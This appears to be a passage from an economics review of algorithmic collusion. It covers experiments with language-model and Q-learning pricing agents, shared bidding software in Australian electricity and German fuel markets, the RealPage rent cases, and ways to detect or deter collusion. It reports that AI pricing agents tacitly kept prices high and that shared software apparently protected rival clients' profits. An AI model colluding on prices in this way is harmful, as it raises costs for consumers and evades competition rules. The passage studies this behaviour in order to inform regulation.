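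Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Markets that paired Gemini with another model had a higher profit gain than the average of the two models' single-model markets, although with GPT the effect changed sign between two batches of ten runs. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and stopped lowering their prices while they were still high. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model average, and after correction for multiple comparisons this held in only one of two statistical tests. The number of different models may not be the reason, because this market also contained a GPT agent, and two GPT agents were enough to keep almost any market from settling.

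Agents that undercut their rivals profited more than the agents that kept prices high. When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79, which gave the DeepSeek agents a profit gain of 0.87 against 0.59 for Gemini. After the first 30 rounds, the Gemini agents lowered their price in the round following a new undercut only 22 percent of the time. Claude agents did so 18 percent of the time.

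Such weak retaliation makes it doubtful that fear of a price war kept prices up. If one seller cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price, its profit for the round would rise from 0.20 to 0.34. The agents may instead have stopped looking for better prices. In four runs with only Gemini agents, all sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although any of them could have earned far more by charging less.

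*Who Leads and Who Collects* also summarises a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of agents chose quantities. The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Buying from different AI providers may therefore do little on its own to prevent collusion between companies, at least in markets this small.

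### Few runs, short markets and sensitive prompts

Ten runs are enough to show a large difference between three sellers and four for one model and one prompt. They are much weaker evidence about other models, and the three runs of the five-firm Cournot market are weaker evidence still. The runs were also short, since 1,000 rounds take about a week at one price change every ten minutes. Because Keppo and colleagues stopped each run once prices agreed, their experiment cannot show whether collusion would have lasted. It also does not show whether five sellers would eventually have colluded. Some groups of people in Cournot markets did so only after hundreds of rounds.

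A different model can also change what a result means. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their two-seller tests with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient agents charged 2.31, which the researchers report as a 57 percent rise and a more extreme version of their main result. But that price is well above the monopoly price of 1.92, and the profit gain works out at only 0.14. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered the price to 2.00 and raised the profit gain to about 0.96. The difference in patience therefore weakened collusion as measured by price, but brought the sellers close to a perfect cartel as measured by profit. Two short-sighted agents charged 1.05, far below the price that would have earned them the most in a single round.

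Evidence conflicts on whether instructions reduce collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion in tests of three models, including GPT-5-mini. Instructions about patience also have mixed effects. A discount factor of 0 brought the DeepSeek pairs down to the competitive price, but prices stayed at 1.69 when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents only that earlier profit is preferable to later profit.

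The experiments with more than two sellers used GPT-4, a 32-billion-parameter model, or the cheapest models from four companies with little or no reasoning. More capable models might coordinate more easily in large groups, or they might notice sooner when undercutting is profitable. The repeat with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting had only two sellers, so it doesn't show which happens.

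## What counts as a separate agent in real markets?

In the experiments so far, counting the agents was easy because each firm had its own program or decision-maker. In real markets, competing firms often buy pricing software from the same company. If ten hotels all charge what one provider recommends, they may behave more like one competitor than ten, in which case the number of firms overstates the number of independent decision-makers.

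Sharing a pricing software provider can reduce the number of separate agents in a market, and the size of the reduction depends on what the firms share. The provider may give all its clients the same forecasts, so that their prices rise and fall together even though the software maximises each client's profit separately. The software may instead take into account that a price cut by one client costs the other clients money. Those clients would not need to watch and punish one another, as tacit colluders do, because one program would be setting all their prices.

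Providers also have different incentives from their clients. Harrington (2024) points out in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* that a firm designs its own pricing software to profit from using it, while a provider does so to profit from selling it. The provider also knows that its software will compete against itself when rival firms buy it.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu were the first to study widespread adoption of pricing software, using data on German petrol stations. Software based on machine learning became widely available to these stations in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise the method and results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

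No public record shows which stations use such software, so the researchers inferred it from prices. For each station, they looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its price responded to crude oil prices
- how strongly its price responded to local weather

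A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software became available.

Stations that adopt new software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office may subsidise the software for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one station.

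With this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, but did not raise them at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had.

The 2020 working paper gave lower figures of 9 percent on average and 29 percent in duopolies, as cited in *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a study by Australian Energy Market Commission staff. The published figure of almost 40 percent combines markets with two and three stations, so it does not show whether a third station weakens the effect.

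If the software only forecast demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too, so the higher margins probably come from weaker competition. The pricing behaviour supports this. Once all stations in a market had adopted the software, they were no more likely to follow a competitor's price increase, but they were more likely to match a price cut immediately, which discourages undercutting.

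The study cannot show how many separate agents were involved, because the researchers did not observe which software each station used. Harrington names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose software was widely adopted in Germany. A single program may have set the prices of two stations that shared a supplier, while stations with different suppliers may have had separate programs that learned not to undercut each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

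### Batteries that share a bidding program

Researchers know more about the software in Australia's electricity market, where bids are public. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) covers 52 large batteries there from April 2025 to February 2026. The batteries mostly charge during the day, when solar power is plentiful, and sell in the evening. The market operator holds an auction in each region every five minutes. A battery can offer its capacity in up to ten price bands. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand, and pays every accepted seller the price of the last accepted offer.

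Many owners leave these bids to software. They set limits and how much risk they want to take, and the program calculates and submits the bids. Eschenbaum used company filings and other public sources to match 42 of the batteries to 11 providers. Two programs, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of the matched capacity.

In July 2025, the operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held, which gave every program a better measure of how scarce electricity was. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of batteries in the timing of their bid changes, before and after this reform.

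| Pair of batteries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 |

Batteries with the same provider changed their bids at similar times even when they were in different regions. Programs with the same forecasts and update schedule would do this even if each served only its own client, so the timing does not show that the software protected rival clients' profits.

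To separate the two explanations, Eschenbaum looked for profits that batteries could have made but didn't. A battery often offers some of its capacity at a price too high for the auction to accept. Offering part of that capacity at the going price would sell more electricity, but it could also lower the price that every battery in the region receives. If the change would still have raised the owner's total profit, software bidding only for that owner's benefit should have made it.

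1. Estimate what the stored energy would be worth later, since a battery may hold energy back simply to sell it at a better time.
2. Move 10, 25 or 50 percent of the relevant capacity down to the going price and rerun the auction. Eschenbaum used a copy of the operator's clearing program that typically came within five cents per megawatt-hour of the actual price.
3. Calculate how the change affects the owner's profit and the profits of other firms' batteries that use the same provider.

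The original bid makes sense for software that puts a weight λ on those other firms' profits if, on average,

owner's gain + λ × change in other clients' profits ≤ 0

Suppose changing a bid would earn the owner $100 and cost the provider's other clients $125. If λ is 0, nothing justifies forgoing the $100. The original bid makes sense only if λ is at least 0.8. Eschenbaum tested about 49,000 such changes in evening hours and chose the λ between 0 and 1 that left the smallest unexplained gains.

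For both providers, the weight λ was at least 0.75 and mostly 1. At a weight of 1, a provider bids as if a dollar lost by a rival client matters as much as a dollar lost by the owner. This result holds when a provider runs roughly 30 to 70 percent of near-margin battery capacity (capacity offered within one price band of the going price), or about 20 to 60 percent of installed battery capacity.

Below 30 percent, including the other clients' profits hardly improved the fit. Eschenbaum considers 30 percent a real threshold, because the sample was large enough to detect an improvement as large as the one found above it. But joint profit maximisation would affect bids less when the other clients sell little, so some of it may have gone undetected below 30 percent. Above 70 percent, one owner usually held most of the provider's capacity, which left too few cases to test.

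### How well the battery result holds up

Eschenbaum checked several other explanations, including that a bid can look like a mistake only because the price turned out differently than expected. But the pattern was strongest in bids submitted within 15 minutes of the auction, when forecasts are accurate, and disappeared in bids made more than an hour ahead.

A lower price hurts every battery near the going price, so any group of them might have given the same result. To test this, Eschenbaum replaced the provider's other clients with batteries from different providers, matched on number and capacity. None of 500 such groups explained the bids as well as the real one.

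The owners might also have had costs that the calculation left out. Eschenbaum's benchmark for a plausible error is about $11 per megawatt-hour. For Tesla's software, the missing costs would have to be at least $16 to explain the bids, and in two of the four ranges of market share no constant cost per megawatt-hour could explain them. The evidence for Fluence is weaker, since missing costs of $8 to $28, depending on market share, would be enough. The $8 figure is for shares of 30 to 40 percent, just above the threshold.

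These checks support the view that the shared software affects how competitors bid, but they do not reveal how the software works. It might add up its clients' profits, or it might use a rule of thumb that happens to hold back capacity when many of its batteries are near the going price. The estimate also does not show that the owners agreed to anything.

The cost to consumers was modest, at about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year, of which Eschenbaum attributes $3.1 million to Tesla's software and $2.4 million to Fluence's. For each bid, Eschenbaum found the change that would have earned the battery's owner the most, then multiplied the resulting price difference by regional demand. The median price difference was $1.28 per megawatt-hour and the average was $2.70. The calculation changes one battery's bid at a time and holds the others fixed, so it doesn't predict what would happen if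 the providers changed their software. Eschenbaum considers the figure conservative and expects the cost to grow as more batteries connect to the grid.

### Recalculating concentration by provider

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

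Suppose ten firms each have a 10 percent share of a market. Six use provider A, two use provider B, and two have their own software.

| Counted by | Shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | ten of 10% | 10 × 10² = 1,000 | 10 |
| Provider | 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% | 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200 | 2.4 |

These numbers are realistic. Eschenbaum calculates a provider HHI of 4,180 for ten batteries in Queensland, 4,620 for eleven in New South Wales and 4,140 for twelve in Victoria. Each is equivalent to a market with little more than two providers of equal size. South Australia is less concentrated, at 2,010. In Queensland and Victoria, the HHI for batteries is more than twice as high by provider as by owner.

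Counting by provider treats all clients of one provider as a single firm, which is correct only if λ is 1. For other values, the index can weight each pair of a provider's clients by λ, which gives 1,000 + λ × 3,200 in the example. If the software only shares forecasts, λ is 0 and the market has ten separate firms by this measure. If λ is 1 for provider A but 0 for B because B's share is below 30 percent, the index is 4,000.

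In the Cournot market used earlier, the price would be about 21 with ten separate firms. If A's six clients acted as one firm and the other four remained separate, the price would rise to 30. But each of A's clients would earn 67 instead of 119, while each of the other firms would earn 400, because the others expand output when the six restrict theirs, as the outsider does in Selten's cartel model. Joint profit maximisation would benefit A's clients only if at least nine of the ten firms used A.

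A smaller group can gain when the other firms have little spare capacity, as may happen in an electricity market when evening demand is high. A high provider HHI is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the software is maximising joint profit.

### Warnings from Australia's energy authorities

The AEMC, which writes the rules of Australia's electricity market, was concerned about bidding software before these results appeared. Its staff finished their research paper in July 2024, and RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that the commission published it more than a year later. In it, they warn that self-learning programs could reach collusive prices without communicating, as Abada and Lambin's simulated battery fleets appeared to do.

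AEMC staff were concerned because electricity is the same product whoever supplies it, consumers barely react to short-term prices, and ten companies generated nearly 80 percent of the market's electricity in 2023. A 2021 change from half-hourly to five-minute settlement also meant that competitors interact 288 times a day instead of 48. In the paper's example, all generators withhold a tenth of their cheaper capacity, which raises the price for everyone and costs each of them little if a competitor does not withhold.

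The example is hypothetical, and the paper offers no evidence that batteries had colluded. It also notes that many generators sell much of their output in advance under contracts, so they gain less from a high auction price. The staff expect this safeguard to weaken as contracts expire and new ones reflect the higher prices.

RenewEconomy also reports that in the June quarter before the paper's release, the price averaged $478 per megawatt-hour when batteries set it, nearly three times the average when gas generators did. Batteries try to sell when electricity is scarce, so a high average is not in itself a sign of collusion.

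The AEMC paper also advised against publishing information that would reveal a competitor's ability to store electricity. The July 2025 reform released information of this kind. Eschenbaum found that this led batteries to miss fewer profitable changes to their own energy bids. At least one of the tested changes would have earned more than a dollar in 21.7 percent of cases before the reform and 8.8 percent after it. But it also led batteries with the same provider to bid more alike.

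In August 2026 the Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which enforces the market's rules, published guidance on bidding software, the *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin*. The AER expects bids made through an outside provider to reflect each company's own technical limits, portfolio and commercial aims. Companies remain responsible for their bids, and providers can also be liable for breaches. The AER sees a higher risk when the software sends bids directly to the market operator and the company cannot check or change them.

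The bulletin has no legal force of its own. It suggests that companies could keep automatic logs of each bid's inputs, decision logic and result. Detailed logs might help to settle whether the software uses other clients' profits when it calculates a bid, a question Eschenbaum's test leaves open.

### RealPage and apartment rents

The best-known dispute about shared pricing software concerns RealPage, an American company whose program recommends rents to apartment owners. According to RealPage, many owners used to set rents by simple rules of thumb, so better forecasts alone could have made the software worth buying. But tenants who sued in 2022 alleged, in a complaint Harrington quotes, that the owners had agreed among themselves to follow RealPage's prices and to stagger lease renewal dates. Staggering would prevent many apartments from becoming vacant at once and pushing rents down.

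Calder-Wang and Kim collected data on which apartment buildings used pricing software. In the 2023 version of their study, buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in busts than other buildings in the same market, which is what better forecasting would produce. They also found evidence that when more of a market uses the software, rents can rise both in buildings that use it and in those that don't.

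The 2026 version tests whether the software maximises each owner's profit or the joint profit of all owners who use it. As Eschenbaum describes this kind of test, researchers estimate how tenants respond to rents, then calculate what the buildings' costs would have to be under each explanation and check which costs are more plausible. Calder-Wang and Kim conclude that the software takes competitors' profits into account. Their result agrees with the battery study, although the markets and methods are very different.

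### Harrington's test for an unlawful agreement

Even if shared software raises prices, United States law usually requires evidence of an agreement. Buying the software is weak evidence because a firm may want it for its forecasts whatever its rivals do. Harrington therefore proposes a test based on how prices change as more firms adopt the software.

The argument starts from the most a provider can charge a firm, which is the difference between the firm's profit with the software and its profit without it. If firms decide independently whether to buy the software, and it keeps prices above the competitive level, its users earn more, but so does a firm that does not buy it, because it can undercut them. High prices therefore do not make the software more valuable to an individual buyer.

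In what Harrington calls coordinated adoption, the firms agree that either all of them adopt the software or none do. Each firm then compares its profit with what it would earn in a market without the software, so the provider can charge the most by maximising the adopters' joint profit.

The table applies Harrington's formulas to a market with many firms. Each firm sells *a* − 2 × (its own price) + (its rivals' average price) units, where *a* varies with demand and averages 100. Each unit costs 10 to produce.

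| Share of firms that adopt | Adopters' average price, independent adoption | Adopters' average price, coordinated adoption | Non-adopters' price, coordinated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.0 | 42.2 | 40.2 |
| 50% | 40.0 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| 75% | 40.0 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| 100% | 40.0 | 55.0 | – |

With independent adoption, the average price stays at the competitive level of 40 however many firms adopt, and non-adopters charge the same. With coordinated adoption, adopters charge more than non-adopters, and both prices rise with the adoption rate. When every firm has adopted, the price reaches the monopoly level of 55.

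Prices set by the software respond equally strongly to demand in the two cases, and more strongly as adoption grows, so the strength of the response does not help to tell the cases apart. Under this model, synchronised prices, such as those Eschenbaum found among batteries, are therefore not evidence of an agreement.

Calder-Wang and Kim found a rise in rents that fits coordinated adoption. But owners may adopt the software in places where they expect rents to rise, so a court would need evidence that adoption caused the increase. The German margins also rose with adoption, but Harrington's test assumes that the firms use the same provider, and nobody has established that the petrol stations do. Eschenbaum could not compare different adoption rates over time because most batteries already used bidding software.

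The model assumes a single provider, many small firms and a simple demand formula. Harrington reports that an earlier version with two firms gives the same main results if demand varies enough. Courts could use the test as a "plus factor", circumstantial evidence that makes an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Harrington discloses that a defendant in a related case about hotel prices retained him after the research began.

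### Lawsuits and new laws

When Harrington wrote in July 2024, the courts had not decided the private cases against RealPage. The following month, the US Department of Justice and eight states brought their own case. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement with RealPage, which did not admit wrongdoing. The terms bar RealPage from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent, but allow it to train its models on such data that is at least a year old. RealPage also has to remove or redesign features that aligned prices between competing users.

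Hotel guests had less success with a similar claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, holding that the hotels' separate licences for the software did not in themselves restrain trade. The court's reasoning is close to Harrington's distinction between independent and coordinated adoption, although it did not apply his test.

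Two states passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. California's law covers all industries. It forbids firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. New York's law applies only to rental housing and restricts landlords' use of software that combines data from several owners to recommend rents.

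Data rules may not cover every form of joint pricing. A provider could keep each client's private data separate and still design its software to avoid lowering other clients' profits. In the battery market, public bids and prices would already give it much of the information it needs.

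## Does training many separate learners deter collusion?

Giving every small unit in a market its own learning program seems to make the market more competitive, but much of the effect may come from having more competitors. Training programs apart from their future rivals also reduces collusion, at least for a while. Programs that colluded with their training partner mostly stop when they are matched with a rival they did not train with, though some start again if they keep learning. Both approaches require the programs to be properly separate, which is hard to ensure when they share code, data or a base model.

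### What "decentralised" can mean

Researchers call several different arrangements decentralised. Suppose two companies each manage 500 household batteries.

| Arrangement | Number of programs | What each program learns from | Trains with its future rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 2, one per company | its own company's profit | usually |
| Decentralised learning | 1,000, one per battery | its own battery's profit | possibly |
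| Separate training | 2 or 1,000 | its own profit against other opponents | no |
| Centralised training for decentralised execution | 1,000, one per battery | a shared estimate based on all the batteries | yes |

Centralised training for decentralised execution is a common method for training groups of agents. During training, a shared component called a critic receives every agent's observations and actions, and estimates the value of their joint actions. Afterwards each agent acts alone, using only its own observations. An outsider would see 1,000 separate agents, although all of them were trained using the same critic. If the critic's target was the companies' joint profit, the agents could restrict supply together without exchanging messages in the market. *Multi-Agent Deep Hedging* (Eschenbaum, Greber and Szehr, 2025) contrasts this method with fully decentralised training, in which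 the agents share no information while they learn.

Training learners separately does not by itself prevent collusion, since the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues learned independently and still colluded. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) adds that none of the algorithms known to collude has been proven to converge, and summarises tools for calculating how likely a provably convergent algorithm is to collude.

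### A learner for every battery

Abada and Lambin tested decentralised learning in their simulated battery market. *Algorithms in Power Markets*, their conference summary of the work, describes a few companies that each run a fleet of batteries for many households. Abada and Lambin expect such markets to be concentrated because batteries are expensive and the software needs a lot of data.

Each company used one Q-learning program to maximise its households' surplus. The program's only inputs were past market prices and its own payoffs. It had no prior information about how the market worked or that it had competitors, and it could not identify which of them was holding electricity back. Despite this imperfect monitoring, the programs quickly reached seemingly collusive outcomes.

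The market became more competitive when each small unit instead had its own independent program. Abada and Lambin's 2023 article, *Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that a regulator could achieve socially desirable outcomes by enforcing decentralised learning or by intervening while the programs learn. The abstracts of both texts give the direction of these results, but not how far the fleets' profits exceeded the competitive level or how much of that excess disappeared.

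Abada and Lambin call the result intuitive and in line with economic theory, but they thought it needed checking because interacting algorithms can behave unexpectedly. Calvano and colleagues' experiment supports their caution, because four programs raised prices about as much as two did.

### Is it just a larger number of sellers?

Replacing two fleet programs with 1,000 battery programs changes how the software learns. If each program pursues its own battery's profit, the change also raises the number of competitors from two to 1,000, which lowers prices even if nobody was colluding. In the Cournot market used earlier, the price without collusion is 50 with two sellers and 10.12 with 1,000, barely above the cost of 10.

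A fall in price is therefore weak evidence that collusion has ended. Suppose two fleets charge 50, the competitive price for two sellers, and the price drops to 15 after they are split into 1,000 sellers. Customers are far better off, but the profit gain has risen from 0 to 0.16, because full competition among 1,000 sellers would have pushed the price below 15.

An experiment could separate the two effects by giving each battery its own program but rewarding every program with the profit of its whole fleet. The market would then have 1,000 learners but still only two competing interests. If it became more competitive than the market with two fleet programs, separate learning would be the cause, perhaps because it is hard for 500 programs to restrict supply together. If it became more competitive only when each program was rewarded with its own battery's profit, the cause would be the number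 of competitors.

Eschenbaum and Greber (2026), in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, show how much the number of owners alone can affect the outcome. They simulated a platform on which neighbours trade electricity, and either gave 10 kilowatt-hours of battery storage to one owner or split it equally among two or three. Each owner had its own neural network. Strategic owners took into account that selling more lowers the price, while price-taking owners ignored this. The table shows what the community paid the outside grid per day, and how much less the strategic owners sold than price-taking owners.

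| Owners | Cost with strategic owners | Cost with price-taking owners | Extra cost | Sales withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.77 | $2.02 | 37% | 71% |
| 2 | $2.45 | $2.10 | 17% | 34% |
| 3 | $2.30 | $2.28 | 1% | about 0 |

Having three owners removed almost all of the extra cost, with no change in the training method. The withholding can be explained without collusion. A single owner has nobody to collude with. In a more varied version of this market, Eschenbaum and Greber retrained one owner against the fixed behaviour of the others, and that owner saved less than a cent a day, so owners were already close to their best response.

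However, the figures overstate the benefit of splitting up storage, because roughly a third of the narrowing came from higher costs with price-taking owners, not from lower costs with strategic ones. That share is uncertain because each cost varied by about $0.20 between runs.

Abada and Lambin's result could have the same explanation. Their experiment supports dividing control among many competitors, but it does not show that separate learning deters collusion beyond the effect of having more competitors. No one has yet compared the two effects directly.

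### Programs that meet as strangers

In the standard experiments, each of two programs colludes with the opponent it trained against, an arrangement called co-training. A firm that trains its software in a simulation before using it can rarely co-train, because it does not have its competitor's program. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) tests whether collusion survives a change of opponent.

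1. They trained many pairs of Q-learning programs in the market of Calvano and colleagues, with 20 possible prices. Each pair had a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.
2. They took one program from each of two pairs, put them in an identical market and switched off learning.
3. They measured profits over the first 1,000 rounds, and again once prices had settled.

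In training, the average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs, and the programs punished forced price cuts. When a program faced one it had not trained with, the average gain fell to about 0 and stayed there, although nothing else in the market had changed. When the new opponent also had different costs from the training partner, the profit gain fell by 72 percent on average. Most of the remaining gain went to the seller with the lower costs.

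Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that the programs had learned responses that worked only with one partner. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but react differently to a price cut. Suppose one pair learned to cut prices sharply for a round and then return to the high price, while another learned to climb back one step at a time. If a program from the first pair is matched with one from the second, it returns to the high price while the other is still charging less. It treats this as a new price cut and cuts sharply again.

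Average profits near the competitive level do not show that the programs had learned to compete. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) found that two programs that were not trained together can earn less than the competitive profit when learning is switched off. Such programs respond badly to each other, and a firm that noticed the lost profit would probably turn learning back on.

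Eschenbaum and colleagues also tried this, with learning switched on but no random exploration. Profits were above the competitive level within the first 1,000 rounds, and the profit gain eventually became fairly high again. They think this recovery would take too long in a real market. The original training took more than two million rounds on average, or 38 years at one price change every ten minutes.

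They also found that when each program's only input was its own last price, it had to learn a simpler rule, which in markets with higher costs earned high profits against both the opponents it had trained with and new ones. Such a program can hardly punish a rival's price cut, because it cannot detect one, so this is seeming collusion. Even so, firms with similar, simple designs might keep prices high without training together. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore advise competition authorities to look for coordination in how firms design their algorithms. This coordination might be no more than a shared view in the industry of how best to set them up.

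### Strangers that keep learning

Luo and colleagues reached a less reassuring result by letting each firm choose which kind of program to use and how fast it should keep learning. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs, then sorted the programs by how well they had colluded with their partners and how well they coped with an opponent that exploited them. Programs from different pairs then competed for 10,000 rounds, about three months at one price change every 15 minutes. The researchers looked for equilibria, in which neither firm could earn more by choosing a different kind of program or learning rate.

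When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, the profit gain was about 0.70 in one equilibrium and about 0.50 in another, in which firms chose at random among several options. Programs that had trained together could exceed 0.80. Pairing programs that had not trained together therefore reduced the profit gain but did not eliminate it, and the firms had not agreed on anything.

Faster learning probably explains much of the difference from the earlier experiment. In the equilibrium with a profit gain of 0.70, the learning rate was 0.5, compared with 0.15 for Eschenbaum and colleagues. The programs also started with optimistic estimates, scaled to match the profits of successful collusion. When a price earned less than its estimate, the program lowered the estimate and soon tried another price, so it could search for higher profits without choosing prices at random. When the starting estimates were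 more pessimistic, firms did better with cautious programs, and the profit gain was lower. The profit gain was also lower when the programs had less time.

Differences between the sellers mattered even more. When one seller had a unit cost of 1 and the other 0.8, high prices did not last, because the lower-cost seller had more to gain from competing. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but their programs trained together with identical settings. Competing firms often have different costs, so this result limits how far the figures of 0.50 and 0.70 apply.

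The equal-cost results may also overstate the danger because all the programs used the same algorithm and discount factor, and had trained in an exact copy of the market they later entered. Rival firms' software would probably be less alike. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that pairs of trained programs relied on credible threats, so the high profits only appear to be collusion.

For language-model agents, a record of earlier markets can substitute for training together. Luo and colleagues found that agents whose history showed more collusion tended to keep prices high with new opponents, or to return to high prices after an opponent had exploited them. Keeping agents apart beforehand may therefore do little to deter collusion if each arrives with a history of colluding successfully.

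### Firms that choose their own settings

Firms can also choose their programs' settings separately, even if the programs then learn against each other in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) models this choice as a "meta-game" between two software designers. Each designer chooses a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning program.

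In the simulated market, production cost nothing, the programs could charge any whole number from 0 to 6, and the cheaper seller served all customers. Each designer could choose from ten values for each of three settings, which gave 1,000 combinations, and the researchers simulated all one million pairs. Each simulation lasted 40,000 rounds. A designer's score was the program's average profit over the whole run, including the rounds it spent learning.

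The meta-game had a single equilibrium, with a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. With these settings, the programs gave little weight to future profits, and at least one picked a random price in almost half of all rounds. Prices fluctuated, and profits were only slightly above the competitive level.

Joint profits were highest when the two programs had different settings. One learned fast, explored a lot and gave much weight to future profit, while the other learned slowly, explored little, gave weight mostly to profit in the current round, and earned more. These settings were not best responses to each other, so at least one designer could have done better by changing them. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings, which they call algorithm orchestration. In their view this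 is explicit collusion, so high prices set by learning programs would be evidence of an agreement that the law could apply to.

That conclusion depends heavily on how the designers score the programs. When Carissimo and colleagues counted only the programs' earnings after training, the equilibrium discount factor rose from 0.22 to 0.99. A firm that trains its software in a simulation loses no money from bad prices during training, so it may choose a far-sighted program without any agreement. Carissimo and colleagues object that this way of scoring makes sense only if the programs train together. But Luo and colleagues trained programs separately at no cost to the firms, and programs that had not trained together still kept profits high when their costs were equal.

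The meta-game also left little room for collusion to develop. It ran for only 40,000 rounds, whereas the programs of Calvano and colleagues typically needed 850,000. Most collusion experiments let exploration fade over time. Carissimo and colleagues argue that no competing designer would do this, but the designers in their experiment could choose only fixed exploration rates. The experiment is good evidence that firms would not choose collusive settings if they had to learn in the market and bear the losses from their mistakes, but much weaker evidence about software that is fully trained before firms use it.

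### What a central operator does better

Dividing control among many learners can waste electricity. *Multi-Agent Deep Hedging* simulates communities of 4 to 62 households that trade solar power and stored electricity. It compares a central planner that controls every battery with separate neural networks, one for each household. The baseline is a simple rule under which each household stores surplus solar power for its own later use.

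With four households, the planner reduced the community's total cost by 6.1 percent. Separate learners that ignored their own effect on prices saved 3.5 percent, and those that took it into account saved only 1.5 percent. The price-aware learners held back electricity in the evening to keep its price up. Only two of the four types of household had a battery, so a community of four would typically have about two sellers of stored power. Training a separate learner for each household gives little protection against collusion when so few households have power to sell.

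In larger communities, the price-aware learners gained less from this strategy and the planner lost its advantage. With 60 households, the planner could not learn a good plan in the training time allowed, while the separate learners performed about as well as before. This result comes from one planning method with a fixed training time, so it does not rule out efficient central control of a large community.

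The comparison with the planner also overstates what would be lost by splitting up a company fleet that withholds electricity. The planner minimises the total cost of all households, including those that only buy electricity, whereas a company works for its own profit or its own customers.

A market operator may be able to reduce withholding by changing its price formula, without splitting anything up. When Eschenbaum and Greber based the platform's price on the midpoint between the grid's buying and selling prices, strategic behaviour no longer added to the community's costs. But a battery owner without solar panels then had no reason to buy electricity for resale, so the platform lost part of the benefit of storage.

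### Keeping the learners separate

Abada and Lambin call decentralised learning the most direct regulation but also a heavy-handed one. It is also hard to do, because a single household produces very little data for its program to learn from. At one decision an hour, the program would need more than eleven years to complete 100,000 rounds, while a company with 1,000 batteries could collect as much data in about four days. So households would probably buy a program that somebody else had trained, and many might buy the same one.

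It is unclear how much separately trained programs can share before separate training stops deterring collusion. Eschenbaum and colleagues used the same code for all their programs, and training them with different random seeds was enough to break up collusion. Luo and colleagues found that two untrained programs with identical starting values could exceed a profit gain of 0.80 once they learned together. Sharing a starting point may therefore matter more than sharing code. Both experiments had only two sellers, so they do not show what thousands of copies of one program would do. The bids of Australian batteries with the same provider suggest that shared data can also align programs that learn separately.

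Programs trained separately no longer learn in isolation if they keep learning in the market. A regulator could require firms to switch off learning once the software is in use, but the programs could not then adapt to new customers, costs or competitors. The regulator would also have to check that firms complied. According to RenewEconomy, the AEMC expects any method of detecting algorithmic collusion to be extremely expensive and considers it impractical to order companies to retrain their software.

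Carissimo and colleagues propose comparing two sellers' prices with simulated ones, which might reveal some coordination between designers. Prices that are low, noisy and similar would fit independently chosen settings, while steady prices or regular cycles would suggest that the designers had coordinated. But a shop that rarely changes its prices would also look suspicious, even if it used no learning software. The test assumes two Q-learning programs, and Carissimo and colleagues say their greatest limitation is not knowing which algorithms companies use.

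Luo and colleagues suggest measuring how much programs adjust to each other when they meet in the market. Programs that trained together need to change little, while programs that trained separately have to adapt. An unusual lack of adjustment could point to earlier coordination, but an investigator would need access to the software to measure how much the programs adjust.

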